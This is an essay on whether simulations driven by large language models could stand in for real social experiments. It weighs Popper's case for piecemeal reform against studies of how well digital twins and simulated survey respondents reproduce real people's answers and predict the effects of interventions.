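# Simulation as a substitute for real-world social experiments

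## Popper's case for trial and error, and what a simulator would have to replace

A social experiment is a change to some part of a society, such as a new tax or a new kind of school, whose results people can observe and learn from. These experiments are slow, and when one fails, it harms the people living under it. Simulation is a possible substitute. A society simulator is any model that takes a starting state and a design for a society and returns predicted outcomes. With a good enough simulator, a government could test a constitution or an economic system on a computer before anybody had to live under it. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might make such a simulator possible.

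The best-known argument against designing a whole society in advance comes from Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher otherwise famous for his theory that scientific knowledge grows as people propose conjectures and find the errors in them. He applied the same idea to politics in two works he wrote while teaching in New Zealand and later called his "war effort". *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944) deals with the methods of the social sciences. *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which is much longer, attacks the intellectual roots of totalitarianism from Plato onwards.

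Popper used "utopian social engineering" to mean remaking the whole of society according to a blueprint. He admitted that the argument for it is attractive. It holds that rational action needs an aim, so a rational politician should settle at least the outline of the ideal society before choosing the means. In piecemeal social engineering, the reformer may also have an ideal in mind, but looks for the worst existing evils and alters single institutions to reduce them. Popper's examples were health and unemployment insurance, arbitration courts, budgeting against depressions and educational reform. After each change the reformer compares the expected results with the actual ones, as Popper put it in a passage of *The Poverty of Historicism* that Econlib's *fine tuning policy* quotes, and then adjusts. Even a single reform, such as a new tax, can affect a whole society, but the other institutions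 stay in place while it is being tested.

### Why large changes defeat the planner

Popper's case contains several arguments, each of which could be right or wrong independently of the others. Hardly any social action has exactly the expected result, and Popper held that bigger changes bring more surprises. The planners then have to improvise, which he called "unplanned planning". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, in its account of *The Poverty of Historicism*, attributes much of the problem to the people who staff every institution, because no design fully determines what they will do. Planners who discover this are tempted to reshape the people to fit the plan.

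Popper asserted that surprises grow with size more than he explained it. The political philosopher Jacob Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, supplies a mechanism, which he takes from Gerald Gaus. Suppose an economist predicts the effect of a higher minimum wage, and separately the effect of a lower corporate tax. Both predictions contain errors, but when a government makes either change, the economist can compare the prediction with the data and correct the model. A prediction about both changes together inherits both errors and adds a new one, about how the changes interact. If no country has tried the combination, there is nothing to correct it against. Gaus calls this error inflation. For a plan that covers the economy, race and gender relations and global justice at once, Barrett thinks we should have basically no confidence in any forecast. Errors also build up over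 time, since a mistake about next year becomes part of the forecast for the year after. (Popper had a different argument about the long run: nobody can predict knowledge that nobody yet has, and new knowledge changes societies.)

How fast errors grow depends on how strongly institutions depend on one another, which nobody in this debate has measured. If everything strongly affected everything else, small reforms would be as unpredictable as large ones, and Popper's method would fail too. Barrett thinks the record of successful reform rules this out. He suggests that society is "nearly decomposable", Herbert Simon's term for a system whose parts behave almost independently in the short run. The case for piecemeal reform therefore requires enough interdependence to make large plans fail, but not so much that small ones fail too.

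Redesigning a whole society also makes it hard to trace a failure to its cause. If planners alter one institution and things go wrong, that change is the main candidate, though a war or a bad harvest could still mislead them. If they alter ten at once, they have to estimate ten separate effects, forty-five interactions between pairs, and more among larger groups, with a single history as evidence. Popper concluded that reformers learn most by altering one institution at a time, because only then can they see how it fits with the others. Barrett likewise argues that radical experiments tend to have low internal validity, meaning that it is hard to tell what caused the result.

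Popper expected utopians to reply that knowledge requires experiments, and that social experiments must be large because we can learn little about socialism in a country by trying it in one factory or village. He agreed about the village, but thought that experiment had the same fault as the national one, since it also remakes a whole society, though a small one. By contrast, a new penal law or a new kind of life insurance, introduced into ordinary life, is both realistic and limited.

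Popper's argument about power is partly about information. Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for a long time, so whoever attempts it needs strong central authority and has to ignore many complaints. A government that silences unreasonable complaints will also silence reasonable ones, which it needs to find out whether its measures work. Even a well-meaning dictator would have this problem. Popper also objected to authoritarian rule in itself, and better information would not answer that objection.

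Large errors are also hard to undo. When a new insurance scheme goes wrong, the damage is modest and a legislature can amend the scheme. A wholesale plan is harder to change because people who have made great sacrifices for it become attached to it, and powerful interests come to depend on its success. A society also has to keep running while it is rebuilt, and the planners, their helpers and their standards of decency are all part of what they propose to sweep away. Popper's example was Russia, where economic breakdown followed the radical measures of "war communism". Lenin then reversed course and brought back money, markets and private property, but only after a great deal of suffering.

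Rebuilding a society would also take generations, so the people who planned it would not live to finish it. In *The Open Society as an Enemy*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) shows how long even one London railway, the Elizabeth line, took. People first suggested ideas for it in 1919, Parliament approved it in 2008, and its 42 kilometres of track opened in 2022. Over the generations needed to rebuild a society, later leaders may not want what the first ones wanted. If they don't, they would undo their predecessors' work, and the earlier sacrifices would have achieved nothing.

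Popper may have shown only that planners lacked the knowledge they needed in 1945, not that they can never have it. He wrote that we "cannot possess such knowledge", but the reason he gave was a lack of practical experience with this kind of planning. Alexander points out that this reason does not support the word "cannot", since planners may be able to gain experience. If they can, whether utopian engineering is possible depends on conditions that might or might not hold: able and benevolent leaders, successors who keep to the plan, and enough knowledge of what the society needs. Every society has to worry about its leaders and their successors, so the condition about knowledge matters most.

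Alexander nevertheless thinks Popper's suspicion was right, because planners have tried to get the experience and failed, above all in the Soviet Union. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins in a district and only 800 people died, the workshops still made all 1,000. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev complained that sofas were getting bigger and chandeliers dangerously heavy, because planners measured a factory's success by how much raw material it used. These cases are good evidence about planners with crude measures, slow communications and workers who had reason to game the targets, but weaker evidence about a planner with far better measurement and prediction. A simulator is meant to supply the experience of wholesale change that Popper found missing, without anyone having to live through the change.

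### What small steps can miss

Piecemeal reform has its own problems, which explain why people keep returning to the idea of larger-scale planning. Institutions interact, so the effect of two reforms together is not the sum of their separate effects. Barrett calls this combinatorial complexity. More open borders might make the world more just, and so might more generous welfare programmes, but doing both might overload the programmes until they fail. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's theory of the second best is a general result of this kind in economics. They proved that when a market cannot meet all the conditions for an efficient outcome, meeting more of them does not always bring it closer to efficiency.

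The order of reforms also matters. One reform may create an interest group that blocks the next, or provoke a backlash, as Prohibition did in the United States. A government that solves today's worst problem can therefore lose the chance to reach a better arrangement later.

A careful reformer can miss an improvement that requires two reforms at once. Suppose a society scores 10 on some measure of how well people live. Reform A alone would lower the score to 8, and reform B alone would lower it to 9, but the two together would raise it to 15. The reformer tries A, sees things get worse and repeals it, then does the same with B. Each decision is sensible given the evidence, but the society stays at 10.

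Alexander describes the general case using the fitness landscape, an idea from evolutionary biology. Each point on the landscape stands for one combination of policies, and its height shows how good the resulting society is. Someone who only takes steps uphill will usually finish on a local optimum, a peak that is higher than everything around it but may be far below the highest one. Reaching a higher peak means going downhill for a while.

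On this view, Popper offered a false choice between fixing one problem and rebuilding everything. Alexander proposes an intermediate course, multifaceted social engineering, in which reformers change policies on a set of intertwined problems together and accept a temporary loss if the expected gain is large enough. The examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the Attlee government's postwar reforms in Britain, which were broad and popular but did not try to design a whole society.

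It is unclear how much this weakens Popper's case. His own list of piecemeal reforms includes unemployment insurance and budgeting against depressions, both central to the politics of the New Deal, so part of the disagreement is about which reforms count as piecemeal. A more serious problem is that the proposal needs the kind of forecast that Popper said nobody had. A reformer who leads a country downhill has to know that there is a higher peak beyond the valley, because from inside the valley a temporary loss on the way to something better looks the same as a mistake.

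Barrett accepts that narrow problem-solving is short-sighted but rejects the search for an ideal arrangement, because the interactions that trap piecemeal reformers also make long-range forecasts unreliable. Barrett instead proposes making institutions better at improving. They should allow many experiments, keep what works, drop what fails and record what people learned. They could do this through democratic decisions about which experiments to continue, or by letting different jurisdictions try different rules. This is close to Popper's position, with more attention to long-run effects, and all the testing is still done on real people.

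### Why AI has revived the question

People often picture superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, as a planner. It would foresee events better than any government or company, devise better plans and carry them out more efficiently. If such a system existed, the claim that no one can judge a blueprint for a whole society would at least need a new defence.

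In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill rejects utopianism because each generation has been confident about the perfect society and its descendants have found the picture repellent. But he also doubts that piecemeal reform, which solves the most urgent problems one by one, will be enough when superintelligence arrives and many huge problems come together. For instance, a list of urgent problems does not settle whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. His answer, which he calls viatopia, is to aim for an intermediate condition from which society can steer itself well, without fixing the destination. The planning superintelligence suggests a different answer, which is to keep the scope of the utopian plan and move the trial and error into a computer.

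### The parts of a simulator

Popper's argument leaves room for simulation. He expected utopians to argue that societies can be planned in advance because mechanical engineers already plan whole factories that way. He replied that engineers can do this because of the mistakes they have already made on earlier machines, and that even so, few manufacturers would put a new engine into production from a blueprint alone. They build a model first and improve it bit by bit. A society simulator would be the equivalent of that model.

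Any such simulator has four parts. There is a starting state, a description of the society as it is now: who lives in it, what they own, where they work, which laws apply. There is a rule for how the state changes from one period to the next. There is a design, the set of laws and institutions that the planner wants to insert. And there is a score, which turns the resulting history into a judgement of how well things went. In symbols,

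*s*(*t*+1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *d*, *e*(*t*)),

where *s*(*t*) is the state at time *t*, *d* is the design, *e*(*t*) stands for chance events such as droughts or discoveries, and *f* is the rule of change. The computer applies *f* over and over, up to some final period *T*, and a scoring function *W* then assigns a value to the whole sequence of states from *s*(0) to *s*(*T*).

For a reform of unemployment benefit, the starting state might be a list of households with their incomes, savings and jobs. The rule would determine how people find and lose work and how they spend. The design would be the new level of benefit, and the score might be the number of people in poverty after five years. A simulation of a whole society would have the same four parts, but each would be far larger.

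The division matters because prediction and evaluation are different tasks, and Barrett argues that judging any reform requires both. To decide whether a minimum wage would improve justice, one has to predict its effects on unemployment, prices and incomes, and then judge that outcome by some standard of justice. A libertarian and a utilitarian could agree on every predicted effect and still disagree about whether the reform improves justice. A simulator's first three parts deal only with the prediction, so the score has to come from somewhere else.

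The rule of change can take two different forms. In an agent-based model, many individual agents follow rules and interact, producing society-wide patterns. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is the classic small example, and its rule applies to individual households. Each household is content to live among other groups unless its own group is a small minority nearby, in which case it moves away. Every move changes the mix in two neighbourhoods, which can prompt further moves, and the process may end in near-total segregation even though no household sought it.

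A world model predicts how an environment will change, given its present state and an action. Its developers collect many records of a state, an action and the state that followed, then adjust the model's parameters until its predictions match the records, rather than writing its rules by hand. A world model of an economy might take this year's statistics and a proposed interest rate and predict next year's statistics, without representing any individual people.

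The choice between an agent-based model and a world model affects what can go wrong. In an agent-based model, a critic can read the rule for a household and dispute it. The modeller can also add an institution that has never existed, but has to guess how people would behave under it. A world model can learn regularities that no theorist has noticed, but the records it learns from cover only actions that people have taken, so they contain no data on a new kind of society. Builders can also combine the approaches by using a learned model to generate each agent's behaviour.

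### What a perfect simulator would settle

Suppose, to consider the strongest case for the proposal, someone has a perfect simulator. For any design, it returns the outcomes the real society would have, with the right probabilities. It even accounts for what Popper called the Oedipus effect, in which a prediction changes the event it is about.

A perfect simulator would largely remove the problem of tracing failures to causes, so it would be better than piecemeal reform in the respect Popper valued. A planner could run the same society twice, from the same starting state and with the same chance events, changing one institution in the second run. The difference between the two runs is the effect of that change, known as the treatment effect. Ten reforms, each either adopted or not, make 1,024 possible packages. Running each package a hundred times, to average over chance, would take 102,400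 runs, whereas a real country gets only one. Testing every package would also reveal any pair of reforms that are harmful singly but good together.

Failed designs would have no victims either, at least if the simulated people cannot suffer, and a planner could undo any mistake by resetting the simulation to its starting state. Large changes would still have unintended consequences, but these would show up in the simulation before anyone acted. Once a government carries out the chosen design, however, it is as hard to reverse as any other revolution, so the forecast has to be right.

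Popper's argument about silenced complaints involves two uses of complaints. The first is to tell rulers what their measures do to people. A perfect simulator could do this by showing the misery of simulated citizens, without any real citizen having to speak up. The second is to hold rulers to account, since complaints in a democracy can lead to the removal of the government. A ruler who already has an accurate forecast of what people think has less need to listen to them, and one who trusts the forecast too much has an excuse for ignoring them.

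Popper held that the fundamental problem of politics is "the control of the controller" (Cornelissen, 2014, *Politics between philosophy and polemics*). A simulator would raise this problem too, because its owner would decide which designs to run and which results to publish, and would have the power to impose the winning design. Correct forecasts would not limit what the owner could do. The simulator could be used to find the most stable tyranny as easily as the happiest republic, since its owner chooses the score used to rank designs.

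Prediction also cannot determine what that score should be. Cornelissen opens the discussion of Popper with Isaiah Berlin's remark that where people agree on ends, the only questions left are technical ones about means, which "experts or machines" can settle. A perfect simulator would be such a machine. Where people disagree about ends, it would predict what each side's favoured society would be like. That might change some minds, but people would still have to argue about which society to have. Popper doubted that any rational method could fix an ultimate end once and for all. Cornelissen argues that this is a weakness in Popper's own theory too, because Popper separated facts from decisions so strictly that he could not explain how the choice of ends can be rational at all. Piecemeal reform reduces the difficulty without removing it, since people find it easier to agree that hunger or unemployment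 is bad than to agree on an ideal.

Popper's remarks about engineers show why he would not have assumed a perfect simulator, as the discussion so far has. He said that large-scale planning works only where piecemeal work has already supplied many detailed experiences, and only within the range of those experiences. The same condition applies to a simulator, because its builders must derive the rule of change from evidence about existing societies and reforms that people have tried, most of them small. The proposal therefore depends on whether regularities found in that evidence still hold under a design unlike anything in it. For a model built from individuals, the regularities in how people behave matter first.

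## How simulated people are built and how closely they match real ones

In older agent-based models such as Schelling's, each simulated person follows a rule that a researcher wrote by hand. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can replace that rule. Developers train it to predict text, much of it written by people about what they think and do, so it can produce a plausible answer to almost any question in almost anybody's voice. A simulated person that runs on such a model is called a generative agent. If it is built with data about one real person, it is called a digital twin of that person, and anyone can test it by asking both the same question and comparing their answers.

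### From data to an answer

The builder starts with data about someone, and demographic facts are the cheapest to collect. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) gave a model a persona such as a 37-year-old married man in Tennessee with one child and a manufacturing job, then asked whether he owned his home. Survey answers, long interviews and purchase records cost more to collect. Interviews mostly capture what people say about themselves, whereas purchase records capture what they did.

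The data then go into a prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Prompting leaves the model unchanged, so the same model can imitate a retired nurse in one run and a student in the next. Builders can instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further on many people's recorded answers or choices. Joon Sung Park, a computer scientist who runs the simulation company Simile, said in Latent Space's podcast interview *Simulation* that he thinks prompting is enough when a model has already learned the relevant patterns of human behaviour. Otherwise, he said, its builders have to retrain it.

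An agent that does more than answer isolated questions also needs a memory. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and several colleagues put 25 agents in a simulated town called Smallville and gave each a "memory stream", a running record in ordinary language of what had happened to it. Software picked out the relevant entries and added them to the next prompt. In the evaluation, 100 people compared the agents' answers to interview questions and judged how believable they were. Because the agents were invented characters, the evaluation could not test whether their answers were correct, which is the harder standard a digital twin has to meet.

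### 1,052 people and their copies

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each participant talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer had a script of 99 questions, which began with the person's life story and went on to work, health, money, race and politics. It also made up about 82 follow-up questions per person. The participants then answered the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

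To create a copy of a person, the researchers pasted the person's interview transcript into a prompt and told the model to answer "exactly as this person would". Each prompt also included up to four survey questions with their permitted answers, and the model chose an answer to each. The researchers first did this with GPT-4o and later repeated it with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. They did not score 27 survey questions because the interview had asked nearly the same thing, so the model could have found the answers in the transcript.

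The figure people usually quote from this work is 85%, which comes from the original version with GPT-4o. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief by the same team, explains that the copies reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This does not mean the copies got 85% of the answers right, because these participants repeated only 79.5% of their own survey answers the second time. The newer copies built from interviews matched 69.4% of the original answers, so they were wrong about three times in ten. Their score on the same relative measure is 87%, which is 69.4 divided by 79.5.

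| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Copy built from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Copy built from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Copy built from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' data and answers | 75.2% | 95% |
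| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

(Park and colleagues average the ratio person by person, which gives figures up to a point higher.)

Even weak methods score well in the right-hand column. Always picking the most popular answer would score 75%, and demographics add almost nothing to that. Interviews improve the score, and copies that also include the other survey answers close nearly two-thirds of the gap between the demographic copies and the participants' own consistency.

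A score of 100% would not mean a perfect copy either, because dividing by consistency allows for the noise in people's answers but does not cap the score at 100%. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question nine times in ten, depending on their mood. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A copy that always answered "yes" would match 90% of their answers and score about 110% (0.90 ÷ 0.82).

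Some of the copies' success comes from finding answers in the interview transcripts. In a sample of 200 participants, people had directly answered about 10% of the survey questions in their interviews, and the answers to another 31% were implied. For example, one participant mentioned being on disability for about 17 years, so the model could infer that this person had no supervisor at work. On questions that the transcript neither answered nor clearly implied, the interview copies still did five points better than the demographic ones, so the interviews help with more than retrieval, though Park and colleagues do not fully know why. Copies given a random fifth of the transcript reached 67.1% accuracy, almost as high as those given all of it.

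The copies did much worse at the economic games. In one, each of four players receives $4 and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters double and share out equally. On a scale from 0 to 1, copies built from interviews and surveys missed people's choices in the five games by 0.29 on average. Copies built from demographic data missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. When the participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. The two-hour interviews did not help predict what people did when their choices cost them money. This is a serious gap for a society simulator, because taxes, benefits and public services all depend on how people respond to such incentives.

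Three of the researchers co-founded Simile and a fourth holds equity in it, although they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. They made the code public but withheld the interviews to protect participants, so outsiders cannot rebuild the copies.

### A less flattering test

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins that other researchers can rebuild. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. To build each twin, they put one person's answers into a prompt, mainly for GPT-4.1. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, each with a plan registered in advance. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or attitudes to hiring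 algorithms. Each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart.

One measure was accuracy, defined as one minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748 and copies built from demographics alone reached 0.746, so the 500 answers added almost nothing on this measure. The model with no information about the person reached 0.734, and random answers reached 0.629.

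They also measured the correlation between people and their twins on each outcome. This correlation is high when people who score above others have twins who score above other twins. It averaged 0.197 for the twins, compared with 0.145 for demographic copies and 0.080 for the uninformed model. The extra data did help here, but 0.197 is weak, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

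Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. For example, two people of similar background might rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Copies built from demographics alone might answer 3 for both, so each is one point off. Twins built from more detailed data might answer 3 and 5, which are also one point off but in the right order. Such twins could help a government predict who is more likely to object to a policy, but they would be a poor guide to what each person thinks of it.

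The five distortions Peng and colleagues describe include insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the uninformed model's answers than to those of their own human counterparts. Their answers were also stereotyped, in that they were closer to those of demographic copies than to those of the real people. Representation bias means that twins match some groups better than others, and these twins were closest to people who were well educated, well paid and politically moderate. There was also ideological bias, as their answers showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms than the participants' answers did.

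The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins knew too much and reasoned too well, scoring perfectly on factual questions that real people got wrong. They showed the human tendency to stick with a preselected option in a famous published experiment, but not in a newly designed experiment on the same tendency. The model had probably learned the famous result from its training text.

### How both results can be true

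Peng and colleagues report that, in an earlier test by the dataset's creators, the Twin-2K-500 twins predicted answers to questions held back from the original survey 88% as accurately as people's own repeated answers did. The same method can therefore score 88% on this measure and still produce a correlation of only 0.2.

Much of the difference comes from how the studies measured the match. Suppose nearly everyone answers about 9 out of 10 to one question, about 5 to another and about 1 to a third. A copy that answers 9, 5 and 1 for everybody will correlate almost perfectly with each person's answers across the three questions, yet it contains no information about how people differ. Park and colleagues calculated most of their correlations across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question. The 85% is an accuracy figure, but a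 copy can also score much of it by knowing what most people think.

The tasks were different too. The General Social Survey mostly asks about settled opinions and facts about people's lives, and the copies had closely related material to draw on. A copy built from survey answers could use someone's opinion of sex between young teenagers to predict their view of sex before marriage. Peng and colleagues' twins had to use personality tests to predict a person's reaction to an unfamiliar article or product. The data may not have contained the necessary information. When the researchers trained a conventional statistical model on the same background data and up to 650 participants' real answers to a question, its correlation stayed below 0.29.

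Switching to a newer language model has brought small gains or none in how closely simulated people match real ones. Moving from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of Park and colleagues' interview-based copies from 65.6% to 69.4%. Peng and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got their best overall results, a correlation of 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

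Park and colleagues also re-examined the distortions using Opus 5.5. Combining interviews and surveys roughly halved most of them. The spread of the copies' answers rose from 70% of the real spread to 87%, and the copies now agreed more with their own human counterparts (73% of the time) than with an uninformed model (64%). But neither the combined data nor fine-tuning made the copies less hyper-rational in the games, so more information about each person does not seem to fix that problem. Joon Sung Park attributes it to AI companies training their models to reason well, whereas a simulation needs models that are "as dumb as I am".

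The accuracy of simulated people depends on the question. Gao and colleagues measure it for each question as the number of real people a researcher would have to survey before a conventional model trained on their answers predicted as well as the language model. That number was about 600 for home ownership, which makes the language model a useful substitute for a survey, but only about 20 for hourly wages. A society simulator would need to make both kinds of prediction and many others, and its builders could not assume that a simulator accurate on one would be accurate on another.

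### Eight billion personas

Companies nevertheless plan to simulate people on a very large scale. Simile raised more than $300 million in 2026 and reached a valuation of $2 billion, according to Turing Post. *Simulating Society at Scale*, by Index Ventures, a Simile investor, lists the pharmacy chain CVS and the polling company Gallup among Simile's customers. Joon Sung Park told Latent Space that he hopes to simulate all eight billion people on Earth within five or ten years. Simile currently works with tens or hundreds of thousands of people, recruited with their consent. It collects interviews, records of behaviour such as transactions, and results from randomised trials. Most customers use the simulated copies to test products and messages.

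*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 8.3 billion personas, about one for every person alive, though it was not designed to reconstruct identifiable people. Each persona is a list of up to 1,290 attributes, such as age, risk tolerance and hobbies. Software creates the synthetic personas by drawing attributes one at a time, and earlier draws change the odds for later ones. For example, age affects likely education, and a rule excludes native English speakers who know no English. Other personas are based on real material, including Wikipedia biographies, Amazon reviews and surveys. The team released about a million personas and ran 18,189 trials, so almost none of the 8.3 billion have been used in a trial.

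In 400 trials of MatrAIx, a language model judged that agents behaved as their assigned persona required 91.5% of the time. This shows that agents usually keep to their descriptions, but the test did not compare them with real people. When agents powered by GPT-5.5 asked a chatbot for a meal plan, none of the 82 persona attributes that the team examined had a statistically reliable link to whether the agents expected to follow the plan. Li and colleagues recommend the system for screening products, but they write that human studies remain necessary before consequential decisions.

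Large numbers of personas are easy to make, since 33 yes-or-no attributes give 8.6 billion combinations. The combinations must also occur in the right proportions, and an agent given one of them must behave as such a person would. Li and colleagues matched the million released personas to published population figures on age, region, gender and urban or rural residence, but they do not claim that the other attributes are jointly representative. Joon Sung Park, who sells an alternative, made a similar criticism of an earlier collection of a billion personas, arguing that if known statistics were enough, simulation would already be a solved problem.

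More copies reduce only one kind of error. If *N* copies answer a question independently, the expected squared error of their average is

*b*² + *σ*²/*N*,

where *σ* is the spread of their answers and *b* is their bias, meaning how far off they are on average. Adding copies shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' average answer missed the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations. If all of that were bias, a hundred copies would miss by 0.37 and eight billion would miss by 0.35. By Peng and colleagues' calculation, a survey of about ten real people would do roughly as well. A large population does let a planner look at small groups, such as farmers over seventy in one region, and it matters when agents interact. But the copies of those farmers still have to be right.

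Nobody has the data needed to check digital twins of all eight billion people against the real people. *InterviewSim* (2026) notes that the field lacks both datasets and evaluation methods for simulating real individuals at scale.

### Circumstances nobody has met

In all of these tests, the real person was still living in the society they already knew. The two-week retest works because so little changes in two weeks. A society simulator has to predict how people would act after their circumstances have changed, perhaps radically. For example, a tenant might tell an interviewer that rent takes most of her pay and that she never manages to save. In a society that guaranteed everyone a home, she might work fewer hours, start a business or move to another city. Nobody could tell which from her transcript, and she might not know herself. A simulated copy of her could reproduce her current answers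 perfectly and still mispredict her behavior in that society.

Twins can handle some new questions. In Peng and colleagues' study, their answers to new questions correlated with people's answers about as well as the predictions of a conventional model trained on some 180 participants' real answers, and a conventional model can't make predictions without such answers. But the questions concerned familiar subjects, such as news articles, online shops and job applications, which people have discussed at length in the text that language models learn from.

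Tests on sudden upheavals are closer to what a planner needs. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares twins with people across successive waves of the COVID-19 pandemic, because language models may not distinguish data from different periods. But people have also written a great deal about the pandemic. A society that has never existed has no first-hand accounts for a model to learn from and no residents whose answers could be used to check a copy's. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change one circumstance and see whether a model can predict how people's answers shift.

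## How well models predict the effects of a change

To choose between reforms, a government needs to know each one's treatment effect, which is the difference it would make. A simulator can give lifelike answers and still get these effects wrong.

Suppose a government is considering a policy to raise parents' satisfaction with their local schools, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. In reality, satisfaction would be 50 without the policy and 53 with it. Two simulators predict the result.

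| | Without the policy | With the policy | Average error in the answers | Effect of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 50 | 53 | | +3 |
| Simulator A | 60 | 63 | 10 | +3 |
| Simulator B | 52 | 51 | 2 | −1 |

Simulator B's answers are five times closer to the truth than simulator A's, but a government that trusted B would reject a policy that works. A is badly wrong about how satisfied parents are, but its error is the same with and without the policy, so it cancels out when one answer is subtracted from the other. If a simulator's error is *e*₀ without the policy and *e*₁ with it, its error about the effect is *e*₁ − *e*₀. This is 10 − 10 = 0 for A and −2 − 2 = −4 for B.

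Levels still matter for some purposes. If parents start moving their children to private schools when satisfaction falls below 55, they would do so in reality with or without the policy, but never in simulator A. A society simulator that runs for many periods has to get both levels and effects roughly right, because each period's predicted state is the starting point for the next.

### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

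Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, examined whether large language model (LLM) simulators that give more realistic answers also predict effects better. They used an international experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Its organisers randomly assigned participants to one of 11 short exercises about climate change or to a comparison group that did none. One exercise described the scientific consensus, and another asked people to write a letter to future generations. The organisers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, using a work task that could get up to eight trees planted to measure the last.

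Li and Ji had three language models imitate every participant. The models received a profile of the person, including age, education, politics and household appliances, and the text of any exercise the person had done. Their predictions of people's answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale. Two conventional statistical models, trained on real participants' answers, did about as well, with average errors of 23 to 24 points. But the language models' predictions of the exercises' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the conventional models' predictions.

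Predicted effects were also not much more reliable in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic. Across countries, the correlation between the error in the answers and the error in the predicted effects was only 0.10. Li and Ji found the same weak relationship in two more experiments, with a total of 20,785 participants.

Developers who have no experimental results can only tune a simulator to make its answers more realistic. Li and Ji tested this approach by trying several prompts on people from the comparison group. A prompt that included the real answers of six similar participants produced the most realistic answers. In the full experiment, however, it made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the predicted effect on action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt had the model reason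 from a person's values to their beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting an answer. It made the predicted effects more accurate in eight of nine cases, but a developer looking only at realism would have had no clear reason to choose it.

The models predicted behaviour least accurately, as did Park and colleagues' copies in the economic games. Their predictions of people's scores for action were off by 41 to 43 points, compared with about 15 to 18 for belief and policy support. This seems to be partly because they infer what people do from what people think. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and action was just 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated data it was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 with the prompt about values, even though that prompt gave the best predictions of effects overall. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite case, GPT-4o-mini's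 predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, as they should, but its predicted effects on action didn't change in a consistent direction. Telling the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes improved the prediction for one exercise and made it much worse for another.

Li and Ji tested small models that are now old, and all their interventions concerned climate change. Newer models may predict such effects much better. But the warning about realism applies to any model, because the error in a predicted effect is always *e*₁ − *e*₀. We can only find out whether a simulator predicts effects by comparing its predictions with measured effects.

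### Predicting experiments with simulated people

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues made that comparison on a large scale in a July 2026 *Nature* paper. They collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans, covering 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects in total. In a typical experiment, some people read a message about a subject such as vaccines, and then everyone answers the same questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of invented respondents, including their age, education, ethnicity, gender and politics, and had it predict how each would answer with and without the message. The predicted effect was the difference between the two average answers.

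GPT-4 was good at telling strong treatments from weak ones. In an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 476 effects, its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects (Miller, 2025, *Social Science Moves In Silico*). They were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human experts.

The model could have learned the results of published experiments from its training data, so the researchers separately checked studies that were not yet published or posted online when GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation was still high. This result matters more for a society simulator, because a society that has never existed has no published results to learn from. It shows that the model had learned something about how Americans respond to messages in general, though the unpublished experiments were of the same kind as the published ones.

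The ability to predict experimental effects appeared quickly in language models. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had models forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between the forecasts and the real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for its successor, GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts.

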